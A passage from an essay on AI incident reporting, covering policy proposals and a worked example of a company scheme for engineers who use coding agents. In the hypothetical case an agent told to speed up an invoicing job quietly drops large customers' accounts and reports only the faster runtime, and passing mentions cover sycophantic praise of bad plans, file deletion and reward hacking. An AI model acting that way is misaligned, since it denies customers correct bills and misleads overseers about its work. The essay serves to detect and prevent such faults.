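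"Slightly off" is a weak report, but an analyst could have strengthened it with a callback, asking each tester which conversation bothered them and what they had expected the model to answer. If the conversations suggested that the model praised bad plans, staff could write 50 prompts that each describe a bad plan and run them on the old and new versions. If the old version praised 10 of the plans and the new one praised 24, the difference would be unlikely to be due to chance. This work might take a day, and it would give managers a number to consider alongside the ratings.

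The episode also shows why ratings can't replace experience reports. A thumbs-up records that someone liked an answer. A person who enjoys being told that their plan is brilliant has no reason to give a thumbs-down, and won't describe the answer as a fault.

### Proposals for a wider scheme

*An Argument for Hybrid AI Incident Reporting* (Dixon and Frase, March 2024), written for the Center for Security and Emerging Technology, proposes combining three sources of reports. Organisations would have to report certain incidents, individuals and groups could report others under clear guidelines, and the public and journalists could submit what they found. Dixon and Frase argue that each source leaves gaps by itself. They found that voluntary reporting in American healthcare had missed incidents and produced data that analysts could not compare.

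To address the second problem, they propose a common set of minimum requirements, which each agency could adapt to its own field. They also want an independent board to investigate significant incidents, as in transport. They focus on reports to outside bodies, so a company's internal scheme would supply reports to their system without being part of it.

An expert group advising California's government made a similar proposal in 2025. It favoured mandatory reports from developers and voluntary ones from users. It wanted to start with a narrow list of harms and widen it as evidence came in because, it said, some schemes in other fields had collected so many irrelevant reports that useful ones were lost. SB 53 follows this advice in having a short list and a public portal.

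Starting with a narrow range of incidents makes sense for mandatory reports, since companies need to know exactly what the law requires, but it works badly for voluntary ones. If California had asked people only about injuries and catastrophes, nobody would have had a reason to tell the state about an agent that deletes other teams' files. It would be better to have a short mandatory list and a voluntary channel open to anything that surprised the operator.

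Neither proposal relies on separating the people who receive reports from those who can punish, which is what made ASRS work. The California group did cite ASRS as an example of confidential reporting, and suggested that legal safe harbours could encourage people to report. For AI agents, the employer would have to promise not to discipline someone for trusting an agent that turned out to be wrong, and the developer would have to promise not to close the account of someone who describes how they made its agent misbehave. The second promise matters because AI companies' terms of service have often prohibited safety research. In March 2024, more than 350 people signed an open letter asking for protection from such rules.

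An independent body of this kind would cost more than a web form and could not make a developer act. It would be most useful for near misses and puzzling behaviour, which employees could otherwise easily keep to themselves. Reports of deaths and large losses should still go to a regulator.

### Trade secrets, volume and weak incentives

Companies may object that reports would expose their trade secrets. A transcript can reveal a customer's source code and the developer's private instructions to the model. SB 53 deals with this by exempting reports from public records requests, and companies may be able to redact what they call trade secrets even from the versions that legislators see, according to CalMatters (2025). That protects the companies but leaves other operators unaware of faults they could guard against.

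A scheme can publish a description of a hazard without publishing the transcript. For example, "The agent may delete shared files when asked to free up space" reveals nothing about how the developer built the model. If a rival company already knows that agents do this, publishing the description does the developer very little harm.

The second objection is that a scheme for software with so many users would receive more reports than anyone could read. At ten minutes each, one person could read the 3,607 accounts in Reward Hacking in the Wild in about 600 hours, or 15 working weeks. The model that sorted them rated 79 percent as negligible or minor and 3 percent as severe, so an analyst could read the worst 121 in three days. Many reports would describe the same fault in the same model. A national scheme with a million reports would need software to group them, and its staff would still have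 to check samples of the reports the software set aside.

Weak incentives are the more serious problem. Pilots who report to ASRS may escape a penalty, but a person who reports an agent's mistake usually gets nothing. Agarwal and Nene point out that neither of the databases they studied offers any incentive to report, and that four named people submitted about half the incidents in one of them. A public scheme could at least answer each report, though this takes staff.

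An employer has more to offer people who report faults. Engineers have to work with the same agent the next day, so they will report a fault if doing so gets it fixed. They will stop reporting if nothing changes, or if a manager uses the reports to find out who failed to check the agent's work.

### A scheme for 200 engineers

Suppose a company that sells billing software has 200 engineers in 25 teams of eight. Each engineer delegates about 15 tasks a day to agents, which comes to 3,000 tasks a day, or 60,000 in a month of 20 working days. The company buys the agents from an outside developer.

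The company appoints two analysts, who each spend half their time on the scheme. They work outside the engineers' management chain, and no manager can see a reporter's name. The company already holds the transcripts, so it promises not to discipline anyone for accepting an agent's faulty work, however it learns of the mistake, unless the engineer acted maliciously or knowingly hid the fault.

Engineers report by typing a short command, which saves a copy of the transcript, the files as they were before the task, the agent's permissions and the exact model version. This matters because the developer may replace the model next week. The form then asks four questions:

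1. What did you ask the agent to do?
2. What did you expect it to do?
3. What did it do, as far as you can tell without asking it?
4. How did you notice?

An engineer asks an agent to cut the running time of a nightly job that prepares customers' invoices from 40 minutes to under ten. The agent finishes with the message "Optimised the job. It now runs in seven minutes." The next morning the engineer sees that the output file is smaller than usual. They type the command and answer question 2 with "the same invoices, only faster".

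An analyst reads the report that day. A program has already removed passwords and customers' names from the analyst's copy, and the original stays in a locked store that agents can't search. The transcript shows that the agent found a few customers with very large accounts, tried two ways to process those accounts faster, then added a line of code that skipped them. The agent did not mention skipping them in its message. The report now has the second-highest of the five levels of support, "matched to a log".

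The analyst first warns the owner of the invoicing system, who restores the old job before any customer misses a bill. The analyst calls the engineer to ask whether they have seen anything similar. The engineer remembers a report that "got faster" in the spring. They had assumed the agent knew what it was doing.

Next the analyst searches for other cases. In the past three months, engineers asked agents 60 times to speed something up. The analyst spends two days reading the resulting code changes and finds four that dropped some of the data. Engineers had reported only one of them.

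To reproduce the fault, the analyst restores the saved files and gives the same model the same request 50 times. The model skips customers in nine runs, or 18 percent. With only five runs, the analyst would have had a 37 percent chance of missing the fault (0.82⁵).

The analyst writes a hazard statement:

> When asked to shorten a job's running time, the agent sometimes leaves out part of the input and reports only the new time. Customers could receive incomplete invoices or none.

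The owner is the head of developer tools, who can change how the company uses agents but can't retrain the model. That afternoon, the company adds a check that blocks any change to a billing job if the number of invoices falls. The owner also adds a sentence to the agents' standing instructions, requiring the output to stay the same unless the engineer agrees otherwise. In another 50 runs, the agent skips customers once. The company keeps the check because one in 50 would still be too many for invoices.

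The company sends the hazard statement to the agent's developer, with an invented example of the fault that contains no customer data, and asks for a reply within two weeks. It also sends all 200 engineers a note saying what happened, without naming the team or the job. Version histories record who asked for each change, so anyone who knew the job could look up the reporter.

Finally, the analyst turns the case into a permanent test by building a small billing system with invented customers, one of which has a huge account. An honest solution is possible but takes more work than skipping that account. A program compares the invoices before and after, and ignores the agent's own claims of success.

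The company runs this test 50 times whenever the developer releases a new model or someone edits the standing instructions. It rejects any version that skips customers in four or more runs. If the true rate has stayed at one in 50, the test will raise a false alarm about 2 percent of the time. If the rate has gone back to 18 percent, the test will miss it about 1 percent of the time.

The analyst keeps the test out of the company's shared code, where agents might read it, and doesn't send it to the developer. Gray Swan similarly keeps its test items private so that they stay out of training data. If the developer trained a model on this exact test, a pass would show only that the model had learned to handle one invented customer. The analyst therefore writes a few variants, such as a search that skips large documents.

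The analysts also read 100 transcripts a month, chosen at random from the 60,000, to find faults that no engineer noticed. At 15 minutes each, that takes 25 hours. If one transcript in 50 contains an unreported failure, they have an 87 percent chance of finding at least one. The company tells engineers about the sampling in advance and doesn't let managers see which transcripts the analysts read.

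After two years, the scheme might have 40 permanent tests. A team that wants to switch to a cheaper model could run them all overnight and see which old faults return. If each test has a 2 percent chance of a false alarm, about one would fail by chance, so the team should repeat any failed test before rejecting the model.
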